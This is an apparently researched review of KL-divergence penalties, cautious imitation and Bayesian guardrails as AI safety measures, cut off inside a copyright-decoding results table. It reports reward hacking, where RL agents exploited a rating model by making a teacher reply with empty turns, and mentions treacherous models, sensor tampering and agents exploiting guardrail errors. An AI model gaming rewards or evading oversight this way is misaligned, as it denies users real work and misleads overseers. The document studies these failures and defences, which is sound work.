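The agents learned to send empty turns. When the teacher's turn was empty, the student often responded with an empty turn as well, which the rating model scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty turns take few tokens, so more of them fit into an episode. If a normal exchange took 40 tokens and an empty one took 8, an episode could hold six normal exchanges worth at most 6 points in total, or 32 empty ones worth 16.

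The agents used most of their KL budget on the first few replies. After several empty turns, Mixtral predicts more empty turns, so continuing the pattern adds almost no KL divergence. With 20 nats, the agent could reliably keep the student silent and also switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the spacing change, and the agent was only moderately successful at keeping the student silent.

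GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The policy with less room to optimise won every comparison:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agents | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agents | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat agents | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

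Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. Although this halved the average divergence per token, with 10 nats empty replies made up about the same share of the teacher's turns as in the shorter episodes, and with 20 nats they made up a larger share. A longer episode leaves more time after the switch to silence, and staying silent adds little to the KL divergence.

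### What the experiment tests

The theory rests on four claims: an imitation gives some probability to actions that people would never take; an optimiser can build on that probability; policies with near-maximal reward are simple to describe; and an imitation is especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour. Cohen and colleagues consider the experiment evidence for every claim except the third. Saying nothing is simple and probably earns close to the maximum reward, but it is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a complicated plan for seizing control would use as little of the KL budget.

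The evidence that people would never behave this way is also indirect. If a policy's responses always fall within some set, and its KL divergence from the reference is at most 10 nats, then the reference must give that set a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher would repeatedly answer a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. That seems right for real teachers, but Mixtral learned from text of all kinds, which may include blank forms and unfinished scripts, and nobody measured how often that text contains runs of empty turns.

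*ARMOR* (2026), a work on stabilising reinforcement learning for language models, offers some support from a different setting. It resumed training from a model's best version with KL penalties of various strengths, but the penalties did not produce training that was both stable and improving. *ARMOR* explains that KL divergence penalises a policy for producing outputs that are unlikely under the reference, but hardly penalises it for abandoning most of what the reference does. A model can therefore collapse onto a narrow shortcut with little penalty, provided the shortcut already exists in the reference.

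### Objections

Unlike Solomonoff induction, a neural network trained on text does not keep a weight for every program, and it may rule out odd behaviour that the ideal imitation still allows. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is a formal description of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there is a warning about systems that reason more and more carefully. They also cite OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's view that neural networks generalise well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. These arguments make the theorem relevant to real models, but they do not show that a particular model has the weights the proof needs.

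The harm in the experiment was mild. A silent teacher is rude and useless, and Cohen and colleagues describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment was also small, with one base model, one starting transcript and one flawed reward. The agent was a single trainable layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations. A more powerful agent might find worse strategies within the same budget, or the worst ones might exceed it.

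Other objections concern the goal itself. Commenters on the LessWrong post about Cohen and colleagues' work argued that a policy kept close to human behaviour cannot do what humans cannot. One noted that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when reaching it takes steps they would never have thought of, so reward can be a useful guide where imitation is not. Another pointed out that normal behaviour is not always safe. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach would limit superhuman performance. They aim for a system that avoids catastrophe and is still somewhat better than people.

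### Over-optimising a reward model

Researchers had measured the harm from optimising a flawed reward before this theorem offered an explanation for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model to measure the true score cheaply. It used the gold model's outputs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised language models against the proxies. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

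With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fit the gold score well:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β·ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. If α is 2.15 times β, for example, the gold score peaks at 10 nats and returns to its starting value at about 74 nats. Larger proxies gave better gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. Larger policies gained less from the optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence as those of smaller policies.

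Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping early would have. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings, and advised against using KL divergence to compare different training methods, since a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour within a small budget. The agents that learned to stay silent are an example.

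*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted their win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. The effect of the amount of preference data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount but did not identify an explicit law.

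*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also reports that the penalty had little effect. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B against a language model that judged its responses, using KL penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. According to a stronger judge, reward hacking was similar at every weight. Such a penalty limits KL divergence only loosely. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the weight is β, a policy can diverge from the reference by nearly 1/β nats and still score higher than the reference after the penalty is subtracted. This limit is 10 nats at a weight of 0.1 and 1,000 nats at 0.001.

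### Rare errors with enormous rewards

A KL penalty can also fail because of the reward, even if the reference policy is excellent. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the measured reward as the sum of a response's true value and an error. Whether the penalty fails depends on how often the error is extremely large. The probability of an extreme value falls at least exponentially with its size in a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

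Suppose the probability that the error exceeds t is 1/t² under the reference policy. An error above a million then has a probability of 10⁻¹². A new policy can raise that probability to 10⁻⁵ and leave everything else almost unchanged. Its average reward rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.00015 nats, because the log-ratio is large for only one response in 100,000. If the probability of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

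Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the measured reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high measured reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If the true value is light-tailed, such a policy is on average hardly better than the reference. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true value, the best policy under a KL penalty can reach any level of true value if the penalty is weak enough.

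Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, and most of the other evidence also suggested light tails. A direct search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting either. Giving the best text it found in 1% of responses would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Existing reward models therefore do not seem to have this particular problem. However, Kwa and colleagues expect that errors in practice are not independent of true value, so their positive result may not apply, and future rewards could have heavier tails.

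Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents catastrophic Goodhart. It would not have helped in the experiment with Mixtral, where the reward for each reply was already between 0 and 1.

### KL penalties in current training

Cohen and colleagues state that all cutting-edge language models learn under a KL penalty to a predictive base model, and they repeat this in the version they published in July 2025. Published training recipes no longer support the claim. The penalty is still common, but its strength varies, and the reference is often not a base model.

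When the reward comes from a model of human preferences, training still typically includes a KL penalty to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The reference policy is often a model that developers have already trained on example responses.

Practice is more divided for reasoning tasks, where software can often check the answer. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) cites several works that argue for removing the penalty because models move far from their starting point as they learn to reason at length. It keeps the penalty but occasionally replaces the reference with a recent version of the model being trained. According to *CARE-RFT* (2026), the penalty helps a model stay factual and judge its own confidence, but it becomes extremely large for tokens to which the reference gives almost no probability. Models trained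 without the penalty improved more on a mathematics benchmark.

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes unusually detailed training recipes for its large open-weight models. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the training objective includes a KL penalty, but its best strength varies by subject, and in mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trains specialist models by reinforcement learning, with settings close to those of its earlier work. It then trains the final model to minimise a weighted sum of its KL divergences from more than ten of these specialists. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also uses this kind of distillation after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and calls the overall recipe standard.

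The final model thus stays close to teachers already trained to maximise rewards. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a small divergence from the teachers does not bound the divergence from a base model, let alone from people.

Even when a training recipe includes the KL penalty, the software may not apply it exactly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that popular training methods estimate the KL term in a way that biases its gradient. DeepSeek-V3.2's training includes a per-token correction for this bias.

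There is a theoretical reason to keep replacing the reference. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, constructed a problem in which the base model finds a best response within about six attempts on average. A basic form of reinforcement learning drives the probability of that response almost to zero while the average reward rises, and then takes exponentially long to recover. A KL penalty to the base model does not help, because any penalty weak enough to allow the final improvement is too weak to prevent the collapse. Repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest policy avoids the problem because each round can then use a strong penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also found, in experiments on learning from human preferences, that resets worked better than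 a fixed or gradually weakening penalty.

Resetting the reference makes training more effective, but it means there is no general limit on the divergence from the original model. Huang and colleagues also observe that the recipes for leading open models differ widely in basic choices such as which objective to optimise. These recipes and experiments mostly involve open-weight models, so they do not show whether the strongest closed models of late 2026 are still trained with a KL penalty.

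## An imitator that asks for help when unsure

An ordinary learned imitator gives some probability to actions that people would never take, and an optimiser can exploit that probability. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that instead underestimates the probability of every action. With the remaining probability, it asks the person it is imitating for help.

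Earlier theory on imitation assumed that the environment restarts, so that a learner can recover from its mistakes. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda drop that assumption. Their example is a sales representative, who cannot restart a relationship with a client after a bad email.

### How the imitator chooses

The person being imitated is called the demonstrator. The imitator starts with a list of models, each of which is a policy that the demonstrator might be following, and gives each model a prior weight. The list can be infinite and could include every computer program that outputs a policy. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights in the same way as Solomonoff induction, and the results are called posterior weights. At each step, the imitator does the following:

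1. Rank the models by posterior weight.
2. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.
4. With the leftover probability, θ, ask the demonstrator to choose the action.

For example, an email assistant might have three models of how its user treats a certain kind of message, with α = 0.01.

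| Model | Posterior weight | Archive | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Lowest probability | | 0.80 | 0 |

All three models pass the test in step 2. The assistant archives the message with probability 0.80, never deletes it on its own, and asks the user with probability 0.20. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the models' predictions by weight and delete the message 12% of the time, even if C is correct and the user never deletes such messages.

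If B is correct, the cautious assistant archives the message 96% of the time (0.80 on its own, plus 0.20 × 0.80 when it asks), which is 1.2 times the user's own rate. This ratio is at most 1 + θ while the correct model is in the kept set, because the imitator's own probability of taking an action is then no higher than the demonstrator's, and asking adds θ times the demonstrator's probability.

With α = 0.1, the assistant would discard C because its weight, 0.05, is less than a tenth of the total. It would then ask only 10% of the time, but it would delete 10% of messages without asking, even if C is correct.

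### Keeping the true model

The guarantees assume that the demonstrator's true policy is one of the models, with a prior weight w above zero. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model then stays in the kept set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

The proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true model's posterior weight never rises on average. For a positive quantity with this property, the probability of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. The true model's weight starts at w, so the probability that it ever falls below α is at most α/w. Any model with a weight of at least α passes the test.

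If w is 10⁻⁶ and α is 10⁻⁹, the chance of ever losing the true model is at most one in a thousand. Nothing limits the harm in a run where that happens, so this chance has to be added to any bound on risk. Reducing the chance to one in a billion would require an α of 10⁻¹⁵, which keeps many more models and makes the imitator ask for help more often. Choosing α also requires estimating w, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda have no general method for doing so.

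### How often it asks

A second theorem limits the total amount of asking. If there are |A| possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

s = |A|·(24/w + 12)/α³.

The cube appears because the imitator learns only when it asks for help. The proof first bounds the squared disagreement among the kept models at the steps where the imitator sees the demonstrator act. Those steps occur with probability θ, which contributes the third factor of θ.

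A finite sum of cubes means that the chance of asking, θ, approaches zero, but the total number of questions can still be infinite. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would have a finite sum, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never stop asking.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency with three clients. The demonstrator recommends restaurants by choosing yes or no for each of four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the probability of yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹² (about half a million) possible models. A client leaves if the recommendations become more than 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences as under the client's own.

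With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, and the imitator asked for help in about 4% of those. In one run, it was still cautious after 1,000 steps. The model with nearly all of the posterior weight gave one recommendation a probability of 22%, but the imitator gave it 11% because another model it had kept gave it 11%.

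The imitator did far better in the simulation than the theorem guarantees. If every model starts with the same weight, s is about 2×10⁵⁰, while the sum of cubes in a run of 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768. The simulation satisfies the main assumption by design, because the true demonstrator is one of the half-million models.

### Events the demonstrator would rarely cause

The theorem most relevant to safety concerns an event, such as a serious accident, that the demonstrator would cause within t steps with probability q. It requires a fair setting, in which the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Let p be the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the kept set. Then

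p ≤ t²s / [ln(t²s/(27q)) − 3·ln ln(1 + (t²s/q)^(1/3)/3)]³.

An inequality from the proof is easier to interpret:

p ≤ q·exp((t²s/p)^(1/3)).

If the demonstrator would never cause the event, q is zero and so is p. For events that are merely rare, the bound is extremely loose. With two actions, 1,000 steps, a true model that starts with a tenth of the total weight, and α = 0.001, the bound is below 1 only if q is below about 10⁻³⁴⁶⁰⁰⁰. So if the demonstrator's risk is 10⁻⁹, the theorem gives no useful limit on the imitator's risk.

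The looseness arises because likelihood ratios multiply across steps. The ratio at each step is at most 1 + θ, so the ratio over a whole history is at most the product of these factors. The theorem about asking for help bounds θ only on average, so a rare event might consist of exactly those histories in which the imitator asks far more often than usual.

An operator could restore an ordinary ratio cap by shutting the imitator down before the sum of θ passes a chosen total. With a total of 7, the cap would be e⁷, or about 1,100. If the demonstrator's risk were 10⁻⁹, the imitator's would then be at most about 10⁻⁶, plus the chance of losing the true model. But a total of 7 allows only about seven questions on average, and the travel agency needed hundreds. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest letting the demonstrator make every choice for an initial period, which usually raises the true model's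 weight. This period would add nothing to the sum, because the demonstrator's own choices have a likelihood ratio of 1.

### A reference policy for further training

Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator as the reference policy in reinforcement learning, in place of an ordinary base model. Let σ(y) be the probability that the imitator produces a sequence of actions y without asking, let τ be the demonstrator's policy, and let π be the policy in training. While the true model stays in the kept set, σ(y) ≤ τ(y) for every y, so

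KL(π‖σ) = Σ π·ln(π/σ) ≥ Σ π·ln(π/τ) = KL(π‖τ).

A KL budget against the cautious imitation is therefore at least as strict as the same budget against the demonstrator. A ratio cap against the imitation also holds against the demonstrator, since π ≤ Mσ implies π ≤ Mτ. In both cases, q in the bound becomes the demonstrator's risk, so the imitation's mistakes no longer loosen the bound.

As with any KL budget, the protection against rare harms is weak. The method works best at preventing things that people never do, because a finite budget rules those out entirely.

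The drawback is that σ's probabilities add up to less than one, so a policy that always acts has a divergence from σ of at least −ln(1 − θ) at each step. If the imitator would ask 1% of the time, this minimum comes to about 10 nats over 1,000 steps. If the kept models have no action in common, the divergence is infinite. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the trained policy abstain, ideally with a person available to choose when it does. Scoring every interrupted task as zero would encourage the policy to act when its budget allows.

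This proposal is still theoretical. Cohen and colleagues could not test it because nobody knew how to approximate the imitator efficiently, and the approach could also limit superhuman performance. The imitator's guarantee does not hold if the true demonstrator is not among the models it considers, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda expect some mismatch between any computational model and a real person. They think it plausible that the imitator would still avoid bad events that the closest available model rarely causes, but they have not proved this.

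### How many questions are unavoidable

A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about the imitator, described a case in which the imitator must ask many questions. There are N equally weighted models, and at each decision a different wrong model disagrees with the true one. Each answer eliminates only one model, so the imitator needs roughly N, or 1/w, answers.

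Cohen agreed that no better guarantee is possible in general, and added that the bound he proved is worse. But he considered that case unrealistic, because early answers should each rule out at least half of the competing models. At that rate, about 20 answers would narrow a million models down to one.

The disagreement then turned to treacherous models, which predict the demonstrator perfectly until a wrong prediction would do the most damage. Early answers cannot eliminate these models, so the number of questions may depend on their weight relative to the true model. The commenter pointed out that if the true model took 100 more bits to describe than a treacherous one, the treacherous model would have about 2¹⁰⁰ times its weight, and the method would be unworkable. Cohen's best guess was that the true model is simpler, since a treacherous model must compute the correct prediction before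 departing from it. The commenter replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts, as when a short program generates a longer one and then runs it.

Later work shows that some assumption about the demonstrator, or mentor, is necessary. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm that doesn't constantly ask the mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the standard sense for online prediction, the paper's algorithm asks at a rate that approaches zero over time, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent transfer what it learns between similar states, and shows that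 it can then learn to act effectively as well as safely.

### Approximating the kept set

One shortcut is to train several models and take the lowest probability any of them gives each action. Cohen and colleagues call such an ensemble a possible step in the right direction, but they would want a strong argument that it covers every important kind of model that fits the data before using it where catastrophe is possible. If every model in the ensemble overestimates the probability of the same action, the lowest estimate is still too high and the system doesn't ask for help.

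In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) build a similar ensemble for answering questions. They add several small sets of trained weights, called adapters, to one frozen language model, varying the training settings and resampling the data for each adapter. An answer's lower probability is the smallest that any adapter gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. The system commits to an answer only if its lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative. Otherwise it returns all the answers that remain possible.

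On multiple-choice questions, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters committed to an answer 73–91% of the time, and 2–11% of those answers were wrong. When the researchers corrupted the accompanying text, the models committed less often, 65–71% of the time instead of 87–92%, so the adapters did disagree more when the evidence was bad. But given those error rates, agreement among a few adapters trained on the same data is weak evidence about risks of one in a million, although the method was designed to catch wrong answers, not to bound harm.

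In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) analyse how large such a group has to be. Their learner follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and compares it with validators, which are other policies that also fit. It stops at the first disagreement. If a rival policy and K validators are drawn at random from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the learner, so the rival disagrees before all the validators do at most one time in K + 1. They then use game theory to show that validators can be chosen at random in a way that works about as well against every rival, including the true demonstrator.

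The number of validators needed does not depend on the length of the task or the number of candidate policies. A hundred validators would miss the first departure from the demonstrator on about 1% of the test trajectories. By the same argument, reducing that to one in a billion would take about a billion validators, so this result doesn't make very rare harms easy to exclude. The method also needs recordings of the states the demonstrator passes through in the new environment, but not of the actions taken there.

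Another option is to train an adversary to build a single pessimistic model of the world, as the forum post *Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes. This model fits past data almost as well as the best model but predicts low rewards for the agent, which then learns inside it. For instance, if past data always show lying being punished, the model can predict punishment even for lies that no human would detect. The post reports no experiment.

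### Bounding harm from a single action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of caution to theories of the world instead of models of a person. Each theory predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. The paper compares the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The others could outvote that member, but the committee's highest estimate is never below the correct one.

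The theories are weighted by how well they explain past observations, and the kept set has the same definition as before. If the true theory has a prior weight of w and α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm | action, theory) among the kept theories,

with all of these probabilities also conditional on the data so far. The inequality holds at every step and for every possible action at once, because it fails only if the true theory leaves the kept set. A guardrail can then reject any action for which the right-hand side exceeds a threshold C.

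For example, three theories with weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 might put the chance of harm at 0.1%, 0.2% and 30%. The weighted average is 0.4%, so a guardrail that used the average with C = 1% would allow the action. The cautious guardrail would reject it if α is 0.01 or less, but would allow it if α is 0.05, because that excludes the third theory.

Unlike a ratio cap, this bound doesn't need a reference policy with a known rate of harm. But it applies to one action at a time, and small risks add up. If each action independently has a 10% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm in 25 actions is 93%.

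Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also prove two related bounds, which use the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, that theory's estimate is eventually at least as high as the true probability of harm, but they don't show how much data this takes. Without independence, they have to divide the product by δw. With w = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.01, this multiplies the product by 100 million, so the bound is often above 1.

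### The exploding bandit

The experiment tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known list of ten zeros and ones, and a hidden list of the same length determines the rewards. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where its list and the hidden list both have a one, and random noise varies each payout. The machine explodes, ending the episode, if a single reward exceeds a threshold set at about the expected average reward of the best arm. Choosing arms with higher average rewards therefore makes an explosion more likely.

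The agent could take up to 25 actions, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. They compared the cautious guardrail with three others, based on the average prediction, the bound for independent data, and the true theory.

With α close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the guardrail based on the average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. Even the guardrail that used the true probability of harm allowed many explosions at C = 0.1, because repeated 10% risks accumulate.

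The theorem gave no guarantee for the intermediate values of α. The 1,024 possible hidden lists have equal prior weights, so the guarantee applies only when α is below about 0.001, and 99% confidence requires α below about 10⁻⁵. With larger values, the guardrail still overestimated the risk of most actions, but it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The experiment therefore found no setting that was clearly both safe and useful, even though the problem was small enough for exact calculation.

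### From theories to a working guardrail

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list excessive caution as their first open problem. No matter how much data there is, some simple theory may fit all of it and still predict that a harmless action is dangerous. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour could help rule out such theories.

Computing the bound raises other problems. A practical system would need to estimate the posterior weights and find the most cautious of the theories it has kept each time it considers an action. Complete theories of the world are too large for this, so the bound would have to work with partial explanations. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that neural networks could learn to make these estimates, and that more computing power would bring them closer to the exact posterior without requiring more data.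 A closer estimate would not help if the prior excluded the true theory. The estimates will also contain errors, and an agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit them.

Defining harm is also difficult, because developers would probably describe it in ordinary language, and the system would have to turn that description into something whose probability it can estimate. The system might also confuse harm with what sensors record as harm. A theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts only what the sensors will record fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the sensors. If α is small enough, the kept set is likely to contain both theories until then. If the theory that predicts harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

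*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this programme around a single trained predictor that approximates the posterior average. Its guardrail compares the predicted log-odds of harm if the answer is given with the log-odds if the system abstains, and withholds the answer if the difference exceeds a threshold. For example, if the predicted risk is one in 10,000 with the answer and one in a million without it, the difference is about 4.6.

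They prove that, under assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous predictors are, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm despite the guardrail. The proof measures harm by the exact posterior, not by the true state of the world, and excludes errors caused by too little data or computing power. Because the predictor averages over theories, a danger predicted only by an improbable theory raises the average risk only in proportion to that theory's weight, as in the example where a 30% risk added 0.3 percentage points.

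## Anchored Decoding: spending a divergence budget token by token

A cautious imitator has to work out which actions a person would never take, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently for a language model. The problem is easier for copyright. A developer who doesn't want a model to reproduce a novel can train a reference model without the novel, and that reference model will almost never write a long passage of it by chance. Copyright researchers have used this to build Anchored Decoding, which keeps a strong model close to a trusted one while it writes, and they suggest it could also enforce safety restrictions.

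### Near access-freeness

Under US law, a copyright holder who alleges copying must show that the other party had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) defined access precisely in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. For each protected work C, they assume a safe model that was not trained on C. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its divergence from the safe model for that work is at most k bits.

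If the divergence is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio, this is a ratio cap of 2ᵏ, and

P(copy of C under the model) ≤ 2ᵏ · P(copy of C under the safe model).

A copy here means any response substantially similar to C, so the bound covers near-copies as well as exact ones. Suppose the safe model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 1/25. It then writes the passage with probability 25⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁰. A model within 20 bits of the safe model can be about a million times more likely to write the passage, which raises the probability to only about 10⁻⁶⁴.

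Vyas and colleagues also allow KL divergence, but their bound then assumes that the log-ratio stays close to its average except with some small probability δ. Because δ is added to the bound, a guarantee of one in a billion requires δ to be below one in a billion, which a KL budget alone does not ensure.

The definition compares the two models on the same prompt. If a user pastes in a protected text and asks for it back, the safe model will repeat it, so the other model may too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since nobody blames a word processor when someone pastes a novel into it. Repeating dangerous instructions in this way would be less acceptable, and another method avoids the problem by using a reference that never sees the prompt.

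A developer can get a safe model by training only on licensed text, or on text older than the protected work. Vyas and colleagues also split a dataset in two, with each protected work in only one half, and train a model on each half. They give each response the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescale. If each model reproduces a different memorised work half of the time and the two otherwise agree, the combination reproduces neither work, and its likelihood ratio to either model is at most 2. (A related approach combines several models when nobody knows which of them are safe.)

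### Combining a safe and a risky model

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) designed *Anchored Decoding* for a developer who has a strong model that may have memorised protected text and a weaker model trained only on openly licensed text. The two models run side by side. Let ρₜ and rₜ be the safe and risky models' probabilities for the next token. Among all distributions πₜ whose divergence KL(πₜ‖ρₜ) is within an allowance kₜ, the software finds the one closest to the risky model, meaning the one with the smallest KL(πₜ‖rₜ). The answer is a weighted geometric mean:

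πₜ(v) = ρₜ(v)^(1−w) · rₜ(v)^w / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If the risky model is already within the allowance, w is 1. Otherwise the software searches for the w between 0 and 1 that uses up the allowance exactly.

For example, the risky model might give the next token of a memorised passage a probability of 0.99, while the safe model gives it 0.01. If both models give all other tokens the same relative proportions, following the risky model completely uses 4.5 nats of the budget. With an allowance of 1.6 nats, w is 0.5 and the token's probability is also 0.5.

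The developer chooses a rate k, in nats per token, and a maximum length T. The budget for the whole response is K = kT, and later tokens can use whatever earlier ones leave over. The allowance for token t is

kₜ = max(0, t·k − nats already spent − prefix debt).

The prefix debt makes the start of a response more cautious when the prompt looks like memorised text. He et al. added it because they found that copying mostly begins early in a response. For each prompt token, the software computes the log-ratio of the risky model's probability to the safe model's. The debt is the average of the five largest values, with negative ones counted as zero. If k is 1.5 and the debt is 4, the first two tokens come from the safe model alone and the third has an allowance of 0.5 nats. If the third uses 0.1 nats, the fourth has an allowance of 1.9.

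The divergence spent on each token never exceeds that token's allowance, so the total spent after t tokens is at most t·k, whatever text has appeared, and the total for the full response is at most K. The KL divergence for the whole response is the average of this total over responses, so it is also at most K, as the sequence guarantee requires.

He and colleagues also derive a version that limits the largest likelihood ratio. It sets πₜ(v) to the smaller of c·rₜ(v) and e^(kₜ)·ρₜ(v), where c makes the probabilities sum to one. Log-ratios add up along a response, so the likelihood ratio for the whole response is at most eᴷ. In their tests, this version had a better trade-off between copying and fluency but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy. They mainly use the KL version because they consider a worst-case limit too strict for copyright, where courts compare works as a whole.

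### What the budget guarantees

In *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, Vijayavallabh (2026) measured how unlikely 758 protected passages are under the safe model. For a typical 50-token stretch, −ln ρ was about 160 nats. Once K reaches that value, both the ratio cap and the KL budget allow the model to reproduce the stretch every time. For a 200-token response, K reaches 160 nats at k = 0.8. Vijayavallabh treats k = 3 as the original Anchored Decoding setting, which gives K = 600 nats.

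Below the threshold, the two versions give very different bounds. At k = 0.5, K is 100 nats. The KL budget limits the probability of reproducing the stretch at the start of a response to 63%, while the ratio cap limits it to about 10⁻²⁶. Lowering the 63% limit to 1% would require a KL budget of only 1.5 nats for all 200 tokens.

### Models with different tokenizers

Blending requires both models to assign probabilities to the same tokens, but models trained on openly licensed text often have their own vocabularies. He et al. therefore trained TinyComma, a safe model with 1.8 billion parameters that shares the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 models. For pairs of models with different vocabularies, they blend the probabilities of the next byte instead of the next token.

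ByteSampler, an existing method, converts a model's token probabilities into byte probabilities by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that fit the text so far. For example, after "th", the tokens "the" and "there" both contribute to the probability of "e". The blending rule then works as before, but over 256 possible bytes instead of the token vocabulary. An English token averages about four bytes, so a 200-token response takes about 800 steps, and the same k gives about four times the total budget.

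### Experiments on copying and quality

He and colleagues paired two safe models, TinyComma and the larger Comma 7B, with three risky ones, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout. They prompted each pair with extracts from 16 copyrighted novels and compared the continuations with the originals on six measures, such as the longest run of matching words. To assess quality, they had GPT-4.1 mini rate the fluency of the continuations from 1 to 5 and check the claims in generated biographies of 183 people against web search results.

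The table shows results for TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B, alongside the guarantee for Vijayavallabh's typical 50-token stretch.

| Setting | K for 200 tokens | Guaranteed limit on copying the stretch | Longest copied run, in words | Fluency | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0 | 4×10⁻⁷⁰ | 1.7 | 3.02 | 0.09 |
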